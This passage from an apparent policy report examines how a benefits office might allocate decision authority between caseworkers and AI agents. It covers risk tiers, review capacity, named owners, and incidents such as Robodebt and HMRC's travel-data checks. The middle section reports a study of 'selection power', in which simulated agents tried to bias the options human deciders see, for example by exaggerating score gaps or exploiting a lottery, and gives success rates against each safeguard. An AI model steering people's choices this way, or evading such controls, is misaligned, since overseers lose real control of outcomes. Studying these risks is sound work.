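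Scoring the whole task is the only one of the three options that prevents the first wrong payment. But it requires the agent to declare its plan before it starts, and many agents choose each step based on the result of the last one. The office would need to compare what the agent does with what the caseworker approved, and ask her again when they differ.

Harm that builds up over several decisions is harder to track when it can't be added up in money. Suppose the agent misreads a form and changes a claimant's address. It sends a routine letter to the new address, records after 14 days that the claimant has not replied, and marks her claim as abandoned, which ends her income support. Each step is clerical, and a running total in pounds would stay at zero. Even if the agent had no permission to end payments and a caseworker had to take the last step, the caseworker would see only that the claimant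 had not replied to a letter. To catch the mistake, the caseworker would also need to see that the agent had changed the address two weeks earlier.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, try to include such combinations in the score itself. They rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including whether its actions stand alone or form chains in which one error leads to another, and whether harm can build up across sessions. A single 3 or full autonomy puts the agent in the highest of three tiers. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 has an average of about 1.2, so a scheme based on averages would treat it as low-risk. Liu and colleagues also calculate an average, but it never changes the tier under their rules, because a single 2 is already enough for medium risk.

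Because of this caution, the tiers may not help a benefits office tell which agents need a caseworker's attention. Access to regulated data scores 3, and almost every agent in such an office handles regulated personal data. An agent that drafts appointment letters could therefore land in the same tier as one that ends payments.

The framework can also underrate the risk from a group of agents, because it gives the group the highest tier of any agent in it. Suppose one agent updates addresses and another closes claims when nobody replies. If neither scores above 2 on any dimension, the pair counts as medium-risk, although a wrong address entered by the first could lead the second to close a claim and end someone's income. Liu and colleagues illustrate their framework with an example but have not yet shown that agents in the higher tiers cause more harm.

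### When advice settles the outcome

An office may put a system in a low tier because the system only advises. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that prioritises employment insurance cases for officers gives it 30 points, which puts it at Level I. Officers still decide the cases, but if 500 claims arrive in a week and officers can handle 400, the ranking determines which 100 people wait, even though no official has refused their claims. Park lists both summarising long documents and this kind of sorting among the reasons organisations adopt AI, and points out that a summary affects what information reaches the person who decides.

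A system can influence a decision most directly by controlling which options the official sees. Suppose a claimant misses an appointment, and the rules let the official do nothing, send a warning, reduce the payment or end it. If the system shows the official only the last two, she may choose the milder one and believe she has been lenient. She still has the formal authority to decide, and both options are lawful. The EU court's SCHUFA judgment dealt with a score that largely determined a lender's answer, but here the system can influence the official without giving her a score or recommendation.

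de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, call this "selection power". They work at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, and define the term as the capacity to influence an outcome by shaping the set of possible options, choosing which ones people see, and framing the reasons for each. Their claim is conditional. In many regulated fields where actions are irreversible, they argue, selection power is often a greater risk than poor reasoning or badly chosen objectives. Checks on the final action do not address it, because every option that reaches the decider may pass them.

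One proposal would let an AI agent reason freely but not select the options a person sees. A separate program with no goals of its own draws up a deliberately long list of candidates. The agent scores them and must give reasons for and against each. Fixed rules then remove unacceptable candidates and keep a varied set of good ones, and a lottery makes the final selection. The agent cannot see the lottery's random numbers until it has finished scoring. Finally, the system shuffles the options before a person sees them.

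De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested the design on 15 simulated tasks in fraud detection, payments monitoring and business reviews. They simulated five ways an agent might try to favour a candidate, and counted an attempt as successful if it biased what people would see without being blocked.

| Attempt to favour a candidate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Exaggerating differences between scores | 83.3% |
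| Keeping every score just above the minimum | 74.8% |
| Giving more arguments in favour than against | 30.0% |
| Varying scores to exploit the lottery | 34.4% |
| Trying to influence the order | 0% |

These averages include runs in which the researchers switched off or altered a safeguard. With every safeguard in place, 45.3 percent of attempts still succeeded. Removing the rule that keeps the options varied raised this to 57.3 percent, which suggests the rule helps. Letting the agent see the random numbers left the overall rate at 45.3 percent, so the evidence for hiding them is weaker than the researchers claim.

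The researchers conclude that an agent can no longer guarantee that its favourite appears, though it can still make this much more likely. This conclusion is tentative because the pool of candidates was small and most combinations had few runs. The simulation also did not include an agent leaving out an option, the abuse that makes the argument worrying. The researchers considered this impossible in their design because the agent does not draw up the list. No one took part as the decider, so the experiment cannot show how much a missing option changes what people choose.

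The argument is plausible even without those results, since nobody can choose an option she doesn't know about. It is still uncertain how often AI systems narrow the options in a harmful way. The benefits office could measure this by showing some officials the system's shortlist and others the full list of lawful responses, then comparing their choices.

Where the rules already define the options, the office could print all four on every file, but somebody still has to write that list. Shariff argues that AI agents move power within an organisation to whoever controls their objectives and permissions, rather than removing it. Power also moves to whoever writes the program that proposes the candidates.

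### Whether classifiers agree

People who assign AI systems to risk tiers often find it hard to classify a system at all. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) sorted AI systems under draft versions of the EU AI Act and found that 18 percent were high-risk, 42 percent were low-risk and 40 percent were unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. The sample contained 106 systems, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024).

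That result is out of date because the final Act differs from the drafts. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) repeated the exercise with the final Act on 628 German startups that develop AI. It could not classify 69 of them, or 11 percent. Of the other 559, it classified 25.4 percent as high-risk, 26.3 percent as subject only to transparency rules, such as telling people they are dealing with AI, and 48.3 percent as low-risk.

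The institute contrasts the 25.4 percent with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. But the Commission's figure is a share of applications, whereas the institute classified each startup by its riskiest product. The startups had 2,451 uses of AI between them, so if each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use, about 6 percent of applications would be high-risk. The study therefore does not show that the Commission was wrong.

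The classification process shows how hard it is to sort uses by risk. Five language models voted on each use, then two people reviewed the result. The models put 197 startups in the high-risk class. The reviewers moved 55 of these to a lower class and moved no others up to high-risk. The reviewers saw the models' answer and reasons first, so they might have disagreed with the models more often if they had worked independently.

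Many of the difficult cases depended on how a customer would use the product. Document analysis might be high-risk in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing. Shift-planning software might be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers, but high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. A developer that doesn't know who will buy the software cannot determine its risk level in advance.

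*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) describes a study in which 78 employees of a large industrial company tried to classify their own systems under the EU AI Act using an online questionnaire. Eleven worked under observation, and only half of those who later gave feedback felt confident using the tool by themselves. Some answered questions about prohibited uses by imagining how someone might misuse their system instead of considering its intended purpose, as the Act requires, and this often led to the wrong class. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question about whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment.

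Clearer guidance may help. The Commission published draft guidelines with examples in May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). Neither the German study nor the industrial one had two teams classify the same systems independently, so they show that people are unsure but don't measure how often they would disagree. An office could measure this with little effort by giving two teams the same 30 decisions and comparing the tiers they choose.

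### Reasons to score low

A Canadian department has a practical reason to prefer Level II, because at Level III it must pay people to make every final decision. It can also see how close its score is to the threshold. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of several such questionnaires, notes that Canada's was the only one to score closed questions as the user answered them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page adds that answers aren't stored and that departments may use the questionnaire as often as they need. A project with 88 of the 169 risk points is at 52 percent, which is Level III. If the team revises an answer and the score falls by four points, the project drops to just under 50 percent, which is Level II.

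None of this shows that departments do it. The running score also has a legitimate use, because a team can learn early which features make its project risky and change the design. But outsiders could rarely tell the difference. According to *Is This Not Enough?*, which examined the assessment of the visa triage system, only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a written explanation, so a reader can see that the department ticked "moderate" but usually not why. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported an early objection that the impact score leaves room for interpretation. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that people can misread such scores when the tool comes with too little documentation and guidance.

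### Outside review, aggregate limits and reclassification

Defenders of tiers can accept most of this and reply that a first classification need not be right if someone corrects it in time. Canada relies partly on outside experts to do this. In its guide to peer review, the Government of Canada (2025) expects published reviews to give departments confidence in a system's quality, help them comply with the directive and increase transparency. But the employment insurance model needed no peer review because it was classified as Level I. A department that scores a system too low can therefore avoid the review most likely to reveal the mistake. Reviewing a random sample of Level I systems would help catch such mistakes at little cost.

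Robodebt also shows that outsiders can examine a scheme without stopping it. Several oversight agencies held inquiries while Robodebt was running. The royal commission later harshly criticized two bodies meant to protect the public, the offices of the Information Commissioner and the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

An aggregate limit can reduce the harm even when nobody has noticed that the tier is wrong. Suppose the benefits office normally refuses 90 of its 900 travel refunds a week, and requires the system to stop once it has refused 180 in a week. A faulty rule that refused every refund would reach the limit at the end of its first day. A smaller fault that wrongly refused 45 extra people a week would never reach it and would cost claimants £46,800 a year, so the office would need audits to find it. The office would also need to stop managers with volume targets from changing the limit, because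 they could raise it to meet those targets.

The third reply is to reclassify systems as they change. The appliedAI Institute advises startups to keep classifying a product throughout its life, and Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or surroundings change. This would catch an agent that began by drafting letters and later gained access to payments. It might not have caught Robodebt, which used income averaging for more than four years while one tribunal after another rejected the method. The evidence about the system changed, but the method did not. A rule fixed in advance could have suspended averaging after the tenth such ruling, whichever tier the department had chosen in 2015.

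## How an institution can choose an arrangement for each kind of decision

A rule for suspending a faulty method is one of several things the benefits office should settle before its system handles any claims. It can settle the rest by answering six questions about each kind of decision, in this order:

1. Does the law, or a principle the office accepts, reserve this decision for a person?
2. Can someone notice a wrong decision and undo it before the harm is lasting?
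3. Who does less harm through errors on the office's own cases: a caseworker, the system, or the two together?
4. Does the office have enough competent reviewers for the arrangement it prefers?
5. What happens if the person who should respond does not?
6. What evidence would give the system more or less authority, and who may make the change?

If the decision is reserved, the office only has to decide whether the system may advise. If nobody could undo a mistake in time, a person must act before the decision takes effect, so the options are consultation, recommendation and approval before action. Otherwise, the office can also consider exception handling and audit after action. It then picks the arrangement that caused the least harm in its own tests and uses the referral rule to decide which cases are worth a caseworker's time.

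The office can sometimes change an answer. If it gives a month's notice before it stops a payment, the claimant has time to object, and the office can correct a mistake before it leaves her unable to pay the rent.

Staffing comes fourth because a shortage of reviewers does not make a decision safer. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, based its arrangement on staffing in 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC, which pays Child Benefit, used travel records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. In a pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that a claimant still worked in Britain, which removed 12 percent of the matches. These staff were not available in time for the full rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process.

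HMRC then suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them to prove where they lived. HMRC's chief executive reported that about 14,400 of the 23,700 claimants whose cases had closed by late July 2026 were eligible (Marks, 2026). That share may be high partly because HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by phone. HMRC also told the auditors that staff, not software, decided each suspension, so the case is evidence about how an office can lose a safeguard rather than about the reliability of AI.

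### Which decisions the law leaves open

Finland has a legal test for the first question. Under the bill, as Hirvonen (2022) described it, a public authority may automate a decision only if the decision involves no discretion or someone has exercised that discretion in advance. The person affected must be able to challenge the decision free of charge, and the decision must state that the authority used automation. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, dates the legislation from 1 May 2023. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* describes the same division between automated and human decisions.

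Under this test, the benefits office could let its system record a change of address but not decide whether a claimant had lied. It could let the system calculate an overpayment once a caseworker had decided to recover it. But the Finnish rules do not show that AI makes such decisions well, because Traficom does not use AI that learns from data to make its automated decisions.

### Four decisions at the benefits office

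The office and its figures are invented. Suppose a panel of senior officials has established the right answers for 2,400 old files, 600 of each of four kinds, and the office has tested three methods of deciding them. The table shows the share of files each method got wrong.

| Decision | Caseworker or official alone | System alone | Person with the system's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of address | 3% | 1% | 1% |
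| Routine renewal | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Recovery of an overpayment | 9% | 12% | 5% |
| Ending a benefit for suspected fraud | 7% | 4% | 6% |

With 600 files, a difference of one percentage point may be due to chance. The panel could not agree on 90 of the fraud files, so the last row covers the other 510. Based on these results and the other questions, the office might choose as follows.

| Decision | Arrangement | Owner | If nobody responds | Appeal | Less authority for the system if | More authority for the system if |
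|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of address | Exception handling | Head of records | A referred change waits, and no letter with a deadline goes out | A caseworker reverses the change the same day | Auditors find eight errors in a month, or a misdirected letter ends a claim | Six months pass below that limit. The office then refers fewer changes |
| Routine renewal | Exception handling, but only a caseworker may refuse or reduce | Head of income support | Payment continues for four weeks at the office's expense | A second caseworker, then an independent tribunal | Errors in the monthly sample exceed a set limit | Caseworkers approve nearly all of one type of referral, and planted errors show that they read them |
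| Recovery of an overpayment | Recommendation | Head of debt recovery | No demand goes out, and the claimant gets a warning after ten days | A second caseworker, with recovery on hold, then the tribunal | A tribunal rejects the method of calculation | A trial shows that it can safely cancel small debts alone |
| Ending a benefit for suspected fraud | Reserved decision, without advice | Director of the office | Payment continues | A second senior official, then the tribunal | It leaves a relevant document out of a file | The office's board allows advice after a public trial |

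**Change of address.** The office can correct an address in seconds, but a claimant can lose her claim if she misses a letter sent to the wrong one. When an address changes, the office therefore sends a message to both the old and new contact details. For the next 60 days, it does not close the claim for lack of a reply unless a caseworker has spoken to the claimant. These safeguards usually leave enough time to correct a mistake before the claim is closed. The system records most of the day's 700 changes itself and refers 35 to staff, such as those where the claimant also changes her bank account.

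Auditors check another 14 a day, or 294 in a month of 21 working days. At an error rate of 1 percent, they should find about three errors a month. If they find eight or more, the office reconsiders the arrangement. They would find that many by chance in about one month in 100 if the error rate had not changed, and in about two months in three if it had tripled. A lower limit would catch faults sooner but cause more false alarms.

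**Routine renewal.** A wrong refusal harms the claimant more than a wrong renewal harms the office, so the system may grant renewals but not refuse them. Similarly, Finnish Customs lets its software approve a customer's request to review a decision, but an official always issues an adverse answer. Of the benefits office's 400 renewals a day, the system refers 60 to staff. If nobody answers a referral before the payment is due to expire, the payment continues. The office writes off any overpayment, because otherwise its own delay would put the claimant in debt.

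**Recovery of an overpayment.** The caseworker and the system do best together here, because the system is better at the arithmetic and she can see whether the office caused the debt. The cause matters even when the sum is correct. In the Department for Work and Pensions' *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer's Allowance*, the British government agreed to reassess the debts of unpaid carers who had followed unclear official guidance between 2015 and summer 2025. It may cancel some debts and refund others. As Robodebt showed, one bad method can create thousands of wrong debts, so a single ruling against the method suspends every case that relies on it.

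Leaving an alert uninvestigated can also harm claimants. Since 2018, the same department has had a service that flags possible overpayments of Carer's Allowance, but the National Audit Office found that the department had investigated only about half of the cases since 2020–21. Some carers then had to repay thousands of pounds after years of overpayment, according to the BBC's *Extra staff to check Carer's Allowance overpayments*. The benefits office therefore warns a claimant ten days after an alert that her payment may be too high, even if no caseworker has opened the file. It does not recover anything it overpays between the alert and the warning.

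**Ending a benefit for suspected fraud.** A senior official decides, because a finding of fraud depends on what the claimant knew and intended. The system may fetch records and show where each came from, but it may not rank claimants or score their honesty. Advice made little difference in the test, and a suspicion score could lead the official to decide before opening the file.

The default is harder to choose. In HMRC's pilot, 61 percent of enquiries found an ineligible claimant, which HMRC took as support for suspending payments at once. Out of every 100 suspensions, 61 correctly stopped a payment and 39 wrongly interrupted one. If all the payments are equal, immediate suspension is worthwhile unless interrupting an eligible family's payment for a week is more than about 1.6 times as bad as paying an ineligible claimant for a week. In the full rollout, only 39 percent were ineligible,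 so immediate suspension was worthwhile only if the interruption was less than about two thirds as bad as the wrong payment. HMRC now gives claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends anything.

### Where the four rules disagree

These choices combine rules that would give different answers on their own. The table shows who would decide under each.

| Decision | By stakes | By accuracy | By the nature of the decision | By track record |
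|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of address | System | System | System | System, after some weeks of approvals |
| Renewal that the system would refuse | Caseworker | System, if it also errs less on refusals | Caseworker, where the rules leave room for judgement | Caseworker, until the system has a record on refusals |
| Recovery of an overpayment | Caseworker | Caseworker with the system's proposal | Caseworker | Caseworker with the system's proposal |
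| Ending a benefit for suspected fraud | Senior official | System | Senior official | Senior official |

The sharpest disagreement is over fraud. Suppose the office considers 500 fraud cases a year, and the panel could agree on the right answer in about 425 of them. Officials get 7 percent of those wrong and the system 4 percent, so reserving the decision for officials means about 13 more mistakes a year. Supporters of the accuracy rule would object to accepting those mistakes for the sake of a principle. Supporters of the reservation would reply that all 500 people deserve a decision from someone who can give her own reasons and answer for them. More testing could change the estimate of 13, but it could not determine how many extra mistakes are acceptable to keep the decision with a person.

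People who sort by stakes have a different reason for keeping the official: they would accept slightly lower average accuracy to avoid a software fault that wrongly ended hundreds of payments in one night. A supporter of accuracy could answer that a daily limit on the number of payments the system may end would prevent that with less loss of accuracy. This dispute is partly about facts, since the office can test whether the limit works, and partly about how much extra ordinary error people should accept to guard against a disaster.

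Under the track-record rule, the office could in principle hand this decision to the system. But if the office demanded an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the 3/n bound would require 30,000 cases without an error, which would take 60 years. In practice, both the rule and the reservation leave the decision with a human, so the two sides can accept the same arrangement for different reasons.

The order of the six questions also favours some values over others. By asking about reversibility before accuracy, the office rules out some arrangements that might produce fewer errors. Someone who gives accuracy more weight would swap the two questions. The office's board should therefore approve the order in public, along with the estimate of 13 extra mistakes, instead of leaving the order to whoever configures the software.

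### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose the office had instead chosen approval before action for everything except fraud. Each day, the system would send reviewers 700 changes of address, 400 renewals and 100 overpayments, or 1,200 referrals in total. At six minutes each, these would take 120 hours to review. A reviewer who works six hours a day can examine 60, so the office would need 20 reviewers. It has five, who can examine 300 a day. If they approved all 1,200, they would have 90 seconds for each.

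The arrangements chosen above require 217 reviews a day: 49 changes of address and 68 renewals, including a daily audit sample of each, and 100 overpayments. The reviews take just under 22 hours in total, so four of the five reviewers could complete them if one were ill. With all five present, they can spend nearly eleven minutes on each overpayment. The other 1,005 decisions take effect without review, and at the error rates in the test, about 13 of them would be wrong each day. Having caseworkers read all 1,005 would probably not help, because caseworkers who saw the system's proposals did no better on either kind of decision.

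**More staff.** The office would need 15 more qualified reviewers, and HMRC's experience with temporary workers shows that headcount alone is not enough. The Department for Work and Pensions chose to add staff for Carer's Allowance. The BBC reports that 20 people were to join a team of just over 70, which aimed to check all alerts instead of half. Staff would grow by less than a third while the number of alerts to check doubled, so each person would have to check more alerts unless the team could drop other work.

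**Slower decisions.** If 1,200 cases arrive each day and five reviewers clear 300, the backlog grows by 900 a day. After 20 working days, 18,000 people are waiting, and clearing their cases would take another 60 working days even if no new ones arrived. Reviewers can clear the backlog from a temporary peak later, but if there are always too few reviewers, it keeps growing. Slowing decisions works better where the office controls how many cases it starts. When HMRC resumed its enquiries in March 2026, it opened at most 50 a week at first, and later about 100, while a separate team checked the handling of every case. The benefits office could likewise pursue fewer overpayments at a time, but it cannot control how often people move house.

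The office could admit that nobody will read 900 of the 1,200 cases before the decisions take effect, and pay for a proper audit afterward. It would remove the caseworker's name from those letters, tell claimants that software made the decision, and hold the head of the scheme responsible. The decisions would be the same as if caseworkers had approved them unread, but claimants would know to check the calculation. This is a reasonable choice for changes of address and for renewals that the system grants. For overpayments, it would abandon the review that reduced errors from 12 percent to 5 percent, so the office should send fewer demands instead.

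Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, reach a similar view from eighteen interviews with senior software practitioners. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the authority an organisation gives an AI system should match the organisation's ability to test, oversee and govern it. Too much authority creates danger, and too little creates needless work. If the hypothesis is right, more autonomy is not in itself a sign of progress, and an office with five reviewers could sensibly choose a different arrangement from one with 20 for the same decision.

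### Who may change an arrangement

HMRC dropped its early payroll check at a workshop of operational staff, analysts and policy staff in May 2025. An internal audit later found that no senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, that no group had the job of approving its expansion, and that nobody had formally assessed the risk. The travel data also covered absences over five years instead of the pilot's 12 months, an unplanned change that HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

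The benefits office can guard against this by naming one owner for each kind of decision, with the power to stop the system. MIT CISR reports that One NZ deploys no AI agent without a named business owner. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial records, while a finance specialist on the AI team managed it day to day. The accounting firm PwC Singapore, one of the companies in IMDA's framework, also names a "use case owner", who is responsible for whether an application suits its purpose and has proper human oversight. A separate team manages changes to the underlying model. In the benefits office, the owner should not be the manager whose bonus depends on clearing the backlog.

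The office also needs a public register of its arrangements. Finnish agencies publish similar records. Job Market Finland has published its decision to automate certain statements on unemployment security, with the legal basis. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, also publishes its decisions to automate, but it does not count a case as automated if software drafts the decision and an officer handles it. The benefits office should register those cases too, because a draft can determine the outcome. Each entry would give the arrangement, the owner, the default and the evidence for the choice. After a change, it would also show the date, the previous arrangement, who approved the new one and who objected.

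Software should enforce the limits in the register. IMDA advises that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a caseworker who may not end a payment could not authorize her agent to end one. It also describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, limits an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks and logs any action outside those limits. IMDA gives no results from the system, but a benefits office could similarly issue a permission that expires every month unless the owner renews it.

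Permissions can still diverge from the written rules. Shariff attributes this to different teams maintaining the two on different schedules. Someone in the office should compare the register each month with the system's actual permissions and a sample of its logged decisions.

As in Bara's scheme, any caseworker could take authority away from the system at once, but here the owner would have two days to confirm or reverse the decision. To give the system more authority, the owner would need both the head of technology and the head of audit to agree. A staff shortage would not count as evidence for giving it more authority. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it cannot staff an exercise as planned.

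Some events should trigger a review even if nobody has asked for a change. IMDA suggests a light review for minor edits to an agent's instructions, a full one for a new model or a change in autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions. HMRC's five-year travel data is a reason to also require a review when the input data changes.

The office should also state how many finished cases it needs before it expands a system's authority. HMRC returned its enquiries to ordinary operation after a closely watched phase that began in March 2026. By late July, according to Marks's September letter, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries but closed only about 650. Almost half of the closed cases involved an ineligible claimant, which he took as a sign that the improved process was finding real errors. But cases that close early can be unrepresentative.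 In the first rollout, the share of closed cases that were ineligible rose from 8 percent at the end of December to 41 percent at the end of February, because ineligible claims took longer to confirm. The benefits office could avoid this problem by using the cases opened in a given month as evidence only after nearly all of them had closed, including any appeals.
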